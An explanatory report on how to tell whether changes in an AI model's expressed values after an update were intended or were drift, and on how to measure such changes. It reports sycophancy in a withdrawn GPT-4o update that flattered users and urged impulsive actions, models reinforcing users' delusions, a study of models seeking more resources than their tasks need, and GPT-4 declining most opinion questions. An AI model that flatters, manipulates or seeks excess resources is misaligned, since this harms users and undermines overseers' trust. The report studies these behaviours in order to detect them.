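# Telling Intended Policy Changes from Unintended Value Drift in AI Model Updates

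## How an AI model's expressed values can change between two dates

On Friday, a chatbot points out flaws in a daily user's plan to leave her job. On Monday, she notices that it agrees with everything she writes. It calls the same plan brave, and when she talks herself out of it, it praises that too. The product has the same name, and nothing on the screen tells her what changed.

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's expressed values are the priorities and stances it shows in its answers and actions, whatever produces them. They include a tendency to flatter, a readiness to refuse, a habit of moralising and a political lean. Attribution means finding out which cause or mix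 of causes changed them.

Such changes are common and reach many people at once. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) says that 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew because the model had begun to flatter and validate its users. It reports that OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. OpenAI had not announced the withdrawn update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, so users learn little from the absence of an announcement.

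### The parts of a deployed assistant

Users talk to a model with other software around it, and the answers they get can change when the model or any of that software changes.

Training changes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, but prompting does not. A fixed set of weights is called a snapshot and is usually identified by a date. A provider can release a new snapshot under an existing name. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a "more measured and grounded" tone without renaming it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The update also reached the API, which lets developers send requests to a model without going through the ChatGPT app, so it probably changed the weights rather than the app's instructions. One name can also refer to two versions at the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation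 but did not change the version in Work and Codex, its products for longer tasks and for programming.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, often unseen by the user. The model reads it in each conversation, so an edit takes effect in the next one without any training. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps start every conversation with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, it supplies current information and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually and objectively; the company revises it periodically, and the revisions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. A system prompt can also shape a model's personality. In January 2026, OpenAI edited GPT-5.2 Instant's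 system prompt to make the model more conversational.

Everything else that shapes an answer belongs to the serving stack: the code that runs the model, the sampling settings that control how random the word choice is, the thinking budget, filters, memory and retrieved text. Some of these parts directly affect the values a model expresses. Memory brings facts about the user into new conversations, and OpenAI has seen it make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it does so broadly. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the company rebuilt Claude's memory on July 10, 2026, replacing a daily summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. Filters can affect refusals. GPT-5.6 has both protections trained into the model and real-time checks, and OpenAI warned in *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* that these safeguards can occasionally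 affect legitimate requests. A user can't tell from a new refusal alone whether the model or a check produced it.

A router is software that chooses which model answers each message. In October 2025 OpenAI redirected conversations with signs of acute distress from its slower reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, so a person in distress could get an answer from a different model than the week before without changing any settings. ChatGPT may also switch to another model when a user reaches a usage limit. The menu can contain an alias, a model name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. In late 2026 the option "Latest" led to GPT-6.2 in the newer menu and to GPT-6 in the older one.

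A model's expressed values can also seem to change when users ask different questions. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. If a model has always flattered people who ask about their relationships but been blunt about spreadsheets, complaints about flattery will rise as relationship questions become more common, even though the system hasn't changed. Likewise, if the user on Monday had spent the previous week asking about code, the contrast she noticed may come from her questions.

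### How post-training changes the weights

Developers train a model's weights in two broad phases. General training on text prediction gives the model its language and most of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Post-training also accounts for most updates to an existing product. Each of the GPT-4o updates, for example, involved new post-training.

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's expressed values. The developer collects a broad set of prompts with ideal responses, written by people or existing models, and trains the model to make those responses more likely. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, including patterns that nobody explicitly chose to teach. If the example responses tend to open with a compliment, the model's responses will tend to as well.

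The second step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt. The developer rates these with reward signals, which are scores for particular qualities, and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated responses more likely. The signals for ChatGPT include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI stressed that both the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the result.

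An example with invented numbers shows why the weighting matters. A model can give two answers to a user who plans to leave a job. The candid answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. One team then improves the use of user feedback, which shifts the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. The candid answer still wins, 0.75 to 0.69, so the team sees no problem in its test. Another team makes a different adjustment that would shift the weights by the same amount on its own, and it sees no problem either. When both changes go into the same model, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.70, even though neither team added a reward for flattery.

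Real reward signals are far messier than this, but developers do combine changes in this way. OpenAI says that, for a typical ChatGPT update, it tests many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combines them into a single model and evaluates that model for launch. Its early assessment of the withdrawn GPT-4o update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have tipped the model towards flattery. This makes attribution harder for outsiders, because a shift in the model's behavior may not have a single cause.

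Academic experiments on small open models give some idea of how each training step changes expressed values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at intervals during post-training and had another model classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so quickly. When they trained a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. When they trained the same model on synthetic task instructions instead, it barely moved towards neutrality, and the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

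Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, changed expressed values less in these experiments. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the better and worse answers in standard datasets expressing nearly the same values, which leaves the model little to learn from the comparison. They call the resulting changes minimal, which seems a slight understatement, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. When they built pairs that did contrast in values, preference training substantially changed the values the models expressed, and the results differed between algorithms. Thumbs-up data may well contain such a contrast in agreeableness, because user feedback sometimes favours the more agreeable answer, as OpenAI noted.

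The training procedure can also exaggerate the opinions in the data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on eleven mixtures of survey answers, in which the share reflecting one demographic group's majority view ranged from none to all. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the group with the larger share of the answers than the data did. The exaggeration shrank when the models reasoned before answering. It depended more on the order of training methods than on the model or the kind of opinion, and swapping the last two stages changed its size. A developer that reordered its training for technical reasons could therefore release a model with stronger opinions, even if the data stayed the same. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on deliberately slanted answers,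 so the effects may differ in size in commercial products.

### Designed, accidental, or outside the model

The simplest explanation for a change is that the developer designed it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT now offers a correction when agreeing would not be useful. A user who found the assistant more argumentative that week was probably seeing an intended change. A change is intended if the developer aimed for its kind, size and scope. Each of these conditions needs its own test, because a developer can try to make a model warmer and end up with one that is warmer than it intended.

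Expressed values can also change as a side effect of training done for another purpose. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in the company's models in part to rewards used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. Mentioning goblins is not a value, but a political slant can spread in a similar way. Liu and colleagues took models with a political slant, had them answer ordinary task questions, including school mathematics, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the slant, although the task data contained no explicit opinion questions. Developers often train one model on another's output, so the new model can pick up the other's values along with the skills it was meant to learn.

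Side effects can be good. On its alignment blog, OpenAI described mixing a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a larger reinforcement-learning run, after which the model did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. OpenAI was looking for this wider effect. Value drift is a change in expressed values between two versions that nobody intended. But Bhatia and colleagues use the term for any shift during training, wanted or not, so its use in their title doesn't indicate whether a change was intended.

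The remaining explanation is that the weights stayed the same and something around them changed. Such a change can be intended or unintended. In January 2026, OpenAI edited a prompt to alter the assistant's personality. That month it also deliberately shortened some thinking times, but unintentionally lowered the "Extended" setting for GPT-5.2 Thinking as well. It restored that setting on February 4.

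One episode can combine all of these. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's programming tool in spring 2026 to a lower default for thinking effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that asked for brevity. Each affected different users on a different schedule, and together they looked like one broad decline. The complaints concerned quality, but a shift in values could easily arise from a similar mix of changes. Launches are often staggered too. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, all users got the model, but enhanced personalisation went first to two paid plans on the web. Two users comparing answers that week could have had the same model but different amounts of personal context.

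### The order of work

Each step below removes explanations that would otherwise spoil the next one, and the cheap checks come before the expensive ones.

1. **Confirm the change.** Answers vary from one attempt to the next, and so do the questions people ask. Anthropic found the early complaints about its programming tool hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The investigator needs the same questions, asked many times, from before and after the date.

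2. **Identify the model.** If a router, a usage limit or an alias put a different model behind the same name, the comparison is between two products, and the question becomes why the provider made the switch.

3. **Separate prompt and serving causes.** The API helps here, because edits to the prompt of an app such as Claude's do not reach it. Someone with access to the prompt can go further and remove its lines one at a time, as Anthropic did to find the instruction that had hurt its tool.

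4. **Read the documents.** Release notes give dates. A behaviour specification, a developer's public document on how its models should behave, gives the target, and in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) the company argued that a public target helps people tell "a bug or a feature". It also conceded that training can lag behind the text or inadvertently teach something that contradicts it, so a mismatch does not identify its own cause.

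5. **Test training causes.** This means comparing snapshots, reward signals and data, ideally by retraining with one ingredient left out. Outsiders can seldom do it with a commercial model. They depend on the developer's postmortem, its published account of what went wrong and why, and on experiments with open models.

6. **Judge.** Only now is it worth asking whether the developer intended the change and who answers for it. The user on Monday may get no further than the third step, and in that case her honest finding is that the assistant became more agreeable, for reasons she can narrow down but not settle.

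## Deciding what makes a change intended

Suppose a developer trains a model to be warmer, expects it to flatter users a little more as a result, and releases it anyway. When users complain, the developer says it never set out to flatter them, and a critic replies that it knew this would happen. Both are telling the truth, but the developer uses "intended" only for what it was trying to do, while the critic also includes what it knowingly allowed. Anyone reporting on a model update should distinguish between these two meanings.

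### Aims and expected effects

The criminal law chapter *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility* gives the usual definitions. An intended effect is one that a person acts in order to bring about. A foreseen side effect is one that the person expects, and might even want, but does not act in order to bring about. So a developer can be pleased with a new behaviour without having intended it.

One way to test whether an effect was intended is to ask whether the plan would have failed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. If the civilians had all fled the night before, the terror bomber's plan would have failed, but the tactical bomber's would still have worked. Likewise, a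 team that trains a model to be warmer can succeed without any increase in flattery, so by this test an increase would be unintended.

According to the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The good effect must outweigh the harm, and on plausible versions the person must also look for less harmful alternatives. The good effect also must not come about through the harm. Suppose a team of developers wants higher user ratings and knows that the model earns them by flattering people. The flattery is then the means of raising the ratings, so it doesn't seem to be a side effect. Philosophers call the difficulty of distinguishing means from side effects the problem of closeness, and they have no agreed solution.

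Philosophers also disagree about whether foreseen side effects are intentional. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house's cistern but says he is only doing his job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) counts the poisoning as intentional, even if the man neither intended nor wanted it, and cites Michael Bratman in support. By Anscombe's own criteria, it was not intentional if he cared only about his wages. An investigator doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does need a separate category for effects that a developer foresaw and accepted.

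Anscombe's method is more useful here than her verdict. She identified intentional actions by asking "Why?" to find the agent's reasons. In the case of OpenAI's goblins, the company rewarded certain answers to encourage a playful style, which it wanted because it was training the Nerdy personality. Goblins are not part of either reason, which fits OpenAI's statement that it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly". Anscombe also denied that the man at the pump could determine his intention by telling himself what he was doing. By the same reasoning, a company's later description of its aim is only evidence of that aim, and plans written before the change are better evidence.

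A change can match the developer's aim and still be unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, which makes him so nervous that he shakes. His intention causes the shaking, but he doesn't shake intentionally. Similarly, a developer might announce a more candid model and add a reward for candour that has no effect, while a mistake in the retraining drops a batch of polite examples and makes the model blunter. The bluntness would be an accident even though it matched the announcement.

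### Whether a company can intend anything

A developer is usually a company, and its employees may want different things. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have intentions of its own, because it can form judgements and goals through its procedures and act on them. These judgements and goals may differ from those of most of its members.

In a hypothetical launch meeting, three reviewers agree that an update should go out only if users want a warmer model and the update is free of flattery. The first accepts both points, the second thinks users want warmth but finds flattery in the update, and the third finds no flattery but doubts that users want warmth. Two of the three accept each point, yet only one thinks the update should go out. The company would therefore release the update if the reviewers voted on each point separately, but not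 if they voted on the release itself. An investigator has to know which procedure the company used, because asking the reviewers afterwards what they wanted would not reveal what the company decided.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to its Model Spec, and people from a range of departments approve the final text. Dozens of employees have written parts of the document. OpenAI says nobody can keep the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. The company can therefore have an intention that no single employee holds in full.

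Bratman treats intentions as plans. People act on a plan, tend not to reconsider it, and reason about how to achieve it. This suggests that a company's intention should leave traces, such as data that someone commissioned for the purpose or a test that a new model had to pass before release. An engineer's private hope that the model will lean left leaves no such traces. If the model later leans left, that hope alone does not mean the company intended it.

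### Five questions and six categories

These distinctions give five questions to ask about any change:

1. **Was the behaviour the aim?** The best evidence is a target, a reward or a set of training examples that singles out the behaviour and predates the change.
2. **Did the developer foresee it and accept it?** General awareness is not enough. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that qualities such as being supportive "can have unintended side effects". That is true of almost any training, and it doesn't show that anyone expected a particular effect.
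3. **Did its size and scope match the aim?** A company that wanted friendlier small talk may not have wanted friendlier medical advice.
4. **Did someone with the authority to do so approve it?** Approval of a training run does not amount to approval of everything the run produces.
5. **Did the developer endorse it only afterwards?** If so, the endorsement says little about the original aim.

OpenAI's release notes contain examples of three of the resulting categories, although not all of them concern values. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which was a designed change. In June 2025 it released a more natural voice for ChatGPT, although tests had shown that the update could cause unexpected variations in tone and pitch. That same month it updated o4-mini to improve the length of answers, but withdrew the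 new version in less than a week because automated monitoring detected more content flags. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI had not expected the increase.

| Category | Was it the aim? | Did the developer foresee it? | Did size and scope match? | Who approved it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone with authority | Fewer teaser phrases in GPT-5.3 Instant |
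| Overshoot | In kind only | Not at this size or scope | No | Someone with authority, but for a smaller change | A model trained for warmth praises every plan (invented) |
| Foreseen side effect | No | Yes, and accepted it | No aim to match | Someone with authority, as a cost of the release | Odd variations in ChatGPT's voice |
| Unforeseen side effect | No | No | No aim to match | Nobody; only the step that caused it had approval | More content flags from o4-mini |
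| Unauthorised edit | Only for the person who made it | No | Not by the company's aims | Nobody with authority | The prompt edit that xAI blamed for its Grok chatbot's behaviour in May 2025 |
| Accident later adopted | Not at first | No | Only against the later aim | Someone with authority, afterwards | A chance habit that users like and the developer then trains for (invented) |

The answer to the second question can change between training and release, because developers decide on each separately. An effect may surprise the people who trained the model but appear in tests before launch. If the company releases the model anyway, the effect counts as a foreseen side effect, because the company could have held the model back. The last row of the table covers accidents that are discovered after release and that the developer then decides to keep.

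Anscombe's comparison of a shopper and a detective helps with this last category. As Michael Thompson (1998) retells it in the encyclopedia article *Intention*, the shopper fills a basket from a list while the detective follows and writes down what goes in. If the list and the basket differ, the shopper changes the basket, but the detective changes the list. A developer that retrains a model to fit its specification acts like the shopper, while one that rewrites the specification to fit the model acts like the detective. The rewritten specification can guide the next training run, so the same behaviour may be an accident in one version and designed in the next, but the rewrite doesn't change what the developer was aiming for the first time.

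### How disapproval affects the judgement

People's views of a change can affect whether they call it intentional. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (Knobe, 2003) describes a study in which 78 people in a Manhattan park read about a company chairman. A vice-president tells him that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants as much profit as possible. He starts the programme, and the environment suffers. Some participants, chosen at random, read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

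The chairman has the same motive in both versions and knows equally well what will happen. Yet 82 per cent of those who read about harm said he had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 per cent of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who knowingly moves soldiers into or out of the line of fire. In that experiment, 77 per cent called the harm intentional and 70 per cent said the help was not. Across both experiments, participants' ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise. The more blame or praise they gave, the more likely they were to call the effect intentional. Richard Holton reports in *Norms and the Knobe effect* that later studies found the same asymmetry in children as young as four and in other languages and cultures.

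If this carries over to chatbots, a user who dislikes a model's new political slant will be quicker to call it deliberate than one who welcomes it. The experiments support this only for effects the developer foresaw, because the chairman always knew what would happen. Knobe also warned that ordinary usage doesn't settle what is truly intentional. Investigators can guard against the bias by describing the change in neutral words and asking whether they would have put it in the same category, on the same evidence, if the slant had gone the other way.

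### Whether training can aim at a behaviour

A sceptic might object that these questions assume too much control, because developers choose data and rewards, not behaviours, and nobody decides sentence by sentence how the model will talk. There is good evidence for this view. In August 2024 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update because experiments and feedback showed that users tended to prefer it, but the company could not tell users exactly how the answers differed. It described its work as adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods. According to The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated*, an OpenAI developer known as Roon said that a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same data.

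But an aim doesn't have to cover every detail. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* gives the example of someone who throws a baseball and breaks a window. The same action is intentional when described as throwing a ball and unintentional when described as breaking a window. A model update can also be intended under one description and unintended under another. OpenAI's release note for the April 2025 GPT-4o update described subtle changes that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. OpenAI later wrote that the update had also fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended.

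The objection also leaves out the release decision. By then the developer can talk to the finished model and compare it with the old one. A developer that releases one candidate because it is less preachy has chosen that behaviour, much as a breeder can choose the calm puppy from a litter without choosing its genes. Developers can also test for fairly specific behaviour. Alongside its account of the Model Spec, OpenAI released a set of tests designed to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples.

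If a developer neither set a target for a detail, such as a turn of phrase, nor looked for it before release, there is no intention behind it to discover. A finding should therefore name the behaviour it covers. For example, "the company intended shorter answers but not colder ones" is more useful than a verdict on the whole update.

### GPT-4o's emojis

On January 29, 2025, OpenAI announced four changes to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three were clear improvements: more recent knowledge, better image understanding, and better results in maths, science and coding. The fourth was "Increased emoji usage". OpenAI wrote that the model was now "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis, perhaps especially if the user used them too, and asked users what they thought. It did not explain whether it had intended the increase or only noticed it.

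An investigator would want to see a target for emoji use set before training, or a reward that favoured emojis, to call the change designed. Listing the change among improvements is weak evidence of design, because developers also use release notes to warn people about things they will notice.

Showing an overshoot would require a target and figures showing that the model went past it. Some users certainly got more than "a bit". In *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user counted 43 emojis in one reply and 56 in the next attempt, and wrote, "I cannot imagine a world where this would be done on purpose." But people who post in a thread with that title are hardly typical, so emoji rates across all conversations before and after the update would be much better evidence.

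If the rise was a foreseen side effect, there should be a record of a different aim, perhaps a friendlier tone, and pre-launch test results showing more emojis. The system prompt is another possible cause. Willison (2025), a blogger who follows changes to such prompts, discussed an instruction to GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe". That could produce more emojis for people who use them, much as OpenAI described. OpenAI removed the instruction in April 2025, and observers reported that it had been there for a long time. If it was new in January, the emojis may have come from the prompt rather than training. A dated copy of the prompt from before the update would help show whether the instruction was new.

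The announcement makes two categories unlikely. The rise in emoji use was probably not an unforeseen side effect, because OpenAI described it in the release note, although the model may have used more emojis than the company expected. An unauthorised edit is also unlikely, because a company would probably not present one to its users as an update. Such an edit would appear in the company's records as a change without approval.

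The remaining possibility is that the rise began as an accident and OpenAI later adopted it. For that to be true, OpenAI would have to have decided after release to keep the extra emojis, or included them in a later training target. Later evidence suggests it did neither. By March 27, 2025, early testers of the next GPT-4o update were reporting slightly fewer emojis, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) presented avoiding "gratuitous emojis" as an improvement.

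The public evidence supports only the conclusion that OpenAI knew about the extra emojis when it announced the update and accepted them. It does not establish whether OpenAI had aimed for them. OpenAI's later dislike of emojis cannot settle that question, but a training plan from before January 29 could.

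## Showing that the values changed at all

The forum user who counted GPT-4o's emojis got 13 more on the second attempt, presumably from the same model moments later, so a gap of that size can appear without any update. Complaints about flattery or political slant are also weak evidence of an update, because few users keep old answers or ask the same question twice.

Researchers need saved answers from old model versions because providers withdraw those versions. *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, a 2023 study, gave the March version of ChatGPT a political quiz and found it 16.9 per cent left-wing. Earlier work, mostly on the January version, had reported 75 per cent. The researchers suspected that an update had caused the difference, but by May they could no longer access the January version to check. The difference may also have come from how the two teams ran the quiz.

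### Asking the same questions again

An investigator should put a fixed set of questions to both versions under the same conditions and save every answer. Each question needs several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six wordings for each of 30 questions on whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needs. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* used 11 wordings for each political statement.

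Kaplan also put every question to every model twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference was zero, so any gap showed how much the measurement varies by chance. The gap looked statistically significant in 2 of 40 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A difference between an old and a new version is evidence of change only if it is clearly larger than these gaps.

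Test settings can create or hide an apparent shift in values. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on sound advice. When both models reasoned before answering, their scores on the resource questions differed by about 1 point, within the noise. With reasoning switched off, they differed by 30 points. If a provider reduces the thinking budget between two tests, an investigator could blame an update for a shift that was already in the weights.

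The interface can also affect how a model behaves. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas and graded ChatGPT's responses. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcement of delusions, through the API as in the ChatGPT app.

Even the order of the questions seems to have an effect. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. The question order changed each day but was the same for both of that day's runs. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day, most likely because of the new order.

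### Keeping the grader the same

Few investigators can read thousands of answers, so another model usually grades them. If that grader changes between the two dates, the results can shift even if the tested model hasn't changed. Suppose a grader labels 40 per cent of the answers as taking a side in March and 47 per cent of the new answers in September. The investigator then runs the saved March answers through the September grader, which labels 45 per cent of them as taking a side. Five points of the seven-point rise therefore came from the grader and two from the model under test.

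The safest procedure is to grade all the old and new answers together at the end, in random order and without dates. The grader should also be a version that nobody can replace during the study. Kirgis and colleagues used a dated snapshot of GPT-5, and Kaplan used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model whose weights an investigator can keep. When Kaplan's grader scored the same 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. The grader contributed only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability in the comparisons, so extra questions would have improved precision more than a better grader would.

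If the style of the answers also changes, a fixed grader's biases may not affect both versions equally, and so may not cancel out as Kaplan argues they do. Model graders tend to favour longer answers, and when Mistral changed its chatbot during Vasilyev's study, the chatbot's comments on the presidents' actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90. A grader with that bias would have favoured the later comments.

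People can check a sample, but they are not a perfect standard either. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the two human graders' ratings of individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and each agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other.

### A rise from 40 to 47 per cent

Suppose an investigator puts 500 independent prompts about immigration to an old and a new version, and the share of answers that take a side rises from 40 to 47 per cent. The standard error measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance:

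√(0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

Dividing the 7-point rise by the standard error gives a z of about 2.2. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.5 per cent of the time, which is below the usual 5 per cent threshold. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 13 points, so the size of the change is quite uncertain.

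The result is significant only if the investigator chose immigration before looking at the answers. If immigration instead stood out among 20 topics, the threshold is too lenient, because 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and so lowers it from 5 to 0.25 per cent. A significant result then requires a z of about 3.0, or a gap of about 9.5 points, and the immigration gap is smaller than that. The investigator can still write new immigration prompts and test that topic alone. Kaplan did something similar after a preliminary run on seven traits, and the shift towards self-interested answers shrank from about 18 points to 12 on the new questions.

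Paraphrases weaken the evidence further. If the 500 prompts are 100 questions in five wordings each, a model that takes a side on one wording will probably do so on the others. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (5 − 1) × r), where r is the correlation between answers to the same question. If r is 0.5, the standard error rises to 5.4 points and z falls to 1.3, so the result is not statistically significant even for a single topic chosen in advance. Repeating the same prompt causes the same problem, because it adds answers but no new questions.

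The investigator can measure how much the difference varies without estimating r. Kaplan drew whole questions at random, with all their paraphrases, and recalculated the difference, repeating this 10,000 times. *DelusionEval* (2026) applied the same idea to chat logs by resampling participants and then their conversations. In its "Delusional" category, GPT-4o scored 18.4 points higher than the older GPT-4 Turbo, with an interval from 14.6 to 22.2.

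Both versions received the same prompts, so the investigator can also count how many answers changed, which the formula above ignores because it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. Suppose again that the 500 prompts are independent, and that 65 answers changed, 50 towards taking a side and 15 away from it. The net rise is still 35 answers, or 7 points, but z is now 35/√65, or about 4.3, which passes even with 20 topics. If 141 answers had changed towards taking a side and 106 away from it, the net rise would be the same, but z would again be about 2.2.

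A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that nothing changed. An unpaired test with 500 prompts would miss a real 7-point shift about 40 per cent of the time, and catching it 80 per cent of the time would take roughly 780 prompts. Anyone who reports no change should also report how large a change the test could have missed. With Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest shift that could be reliably detected was 11 to 23 points.

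### Ability, style and refusals

In 2023 many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The June snapshot of GPT-4 did much worse than the March one when asked whether 500 numbers were prime, which seemed to confirm the users' suspicion.

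The 500 numbers used to test GPT-4 were all prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tested it on 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" in March and "not prime" in June, whatever the number, so testing only primes made a change in its default answer look like a collapse in ability. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. They argued that regular updates leave a model's abilities largely intact but can change which of them it displays.

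A revised version of the study added 500 non-primes, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. But Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random from a range in which more than half are even, while Narayanan and Kapoor used only non-primes with no factor below 30. A model that answers "prime" unless it notices an easy factor would do well on the first set and badly on the second. The June version also no longer worked through the steps when prompted to. Without that instruction, the two versions' accuracy was much closer, at 59.6 and 51.0 per cent. The reply's conclusion therefore still holds after the revision.

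The study contains better evidence about expressed values. Chen and colleagues put 1,506 opinion poll questions to the models, and the share that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 22.1 per cent in June. GPT-4 had become much less ready to give opinions, but this drop reveals little about which opinions it gives. Comparing the few June answers with all the March ones would confuse a change of opinion with a change in which questions got an answer. An investigator should report the share answered first, then compare opinions only on the questions that both versions answered. GPT-3.5 answered almost everything on both dates, and 27 per cent of its answers changed, against 2.8 and 7.0 per cent when the researchers ran the same version twice. That is well beyond noise, but it doesn't show whether the opinions moved in any one direction.

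Format can mislead as well. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in extra quotation marks, and the share that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. After the researchers removed the extra text, 70 per cent of the June answers passed, against 52 per cent in March. A grader that searches for apologies will also mistake some answers for refusals, because some replies open with an apology and then discuss the question at length. GPT-4's refusals also became much shorter in June, which a user could mistake for a colder attitude even if the model refused the same requests.

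Figures from real conversations depend on what people ask. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show any signs of political bias, but that share could rise during an election just because more people ask about politics. The paper also reports that GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors on OpenAI's own evaluation. This is a better basis for comparing versions, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

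### Comparing political values across versions

The 2025 study *Turning right?*, by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, tested several versions of ChatGPT with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. According to Euronews (2025), the researchers repeated its 62 questions more than 3,000 times with each model. Gizmodo reported in *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had moved to the right on both axes by a statistically significant amount, although the models remained left of centre overall.

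Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of the change here, because thousands of repetitions can make even a tiny change detectable. The repetitions also reuse the same 62 questions, so the result may not extend to others. Vasilyev cites earlier work in which models' positions on forced-choice questions changed once they could answer freely. PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* notes that the researchers acknowledged it was difficult to isolate outside variables that may have contributed. The study is evidence that newer versions answered the questionnaire differently, but it can't be used to trace the difference to a particular training step or to a decision by OpenAI.

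*Changing Tunes*, a 2026 study, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks with 200 questions on 12 political topics. The models' answers moved slightly to the right and became more hedged, often when a new version came out. That timing suggests the releases caused the shifts, but a release can change the weights and the software around them at the same time. The questions also came from real changes in regulation, so newer information about those changes may have affected some of the answers.

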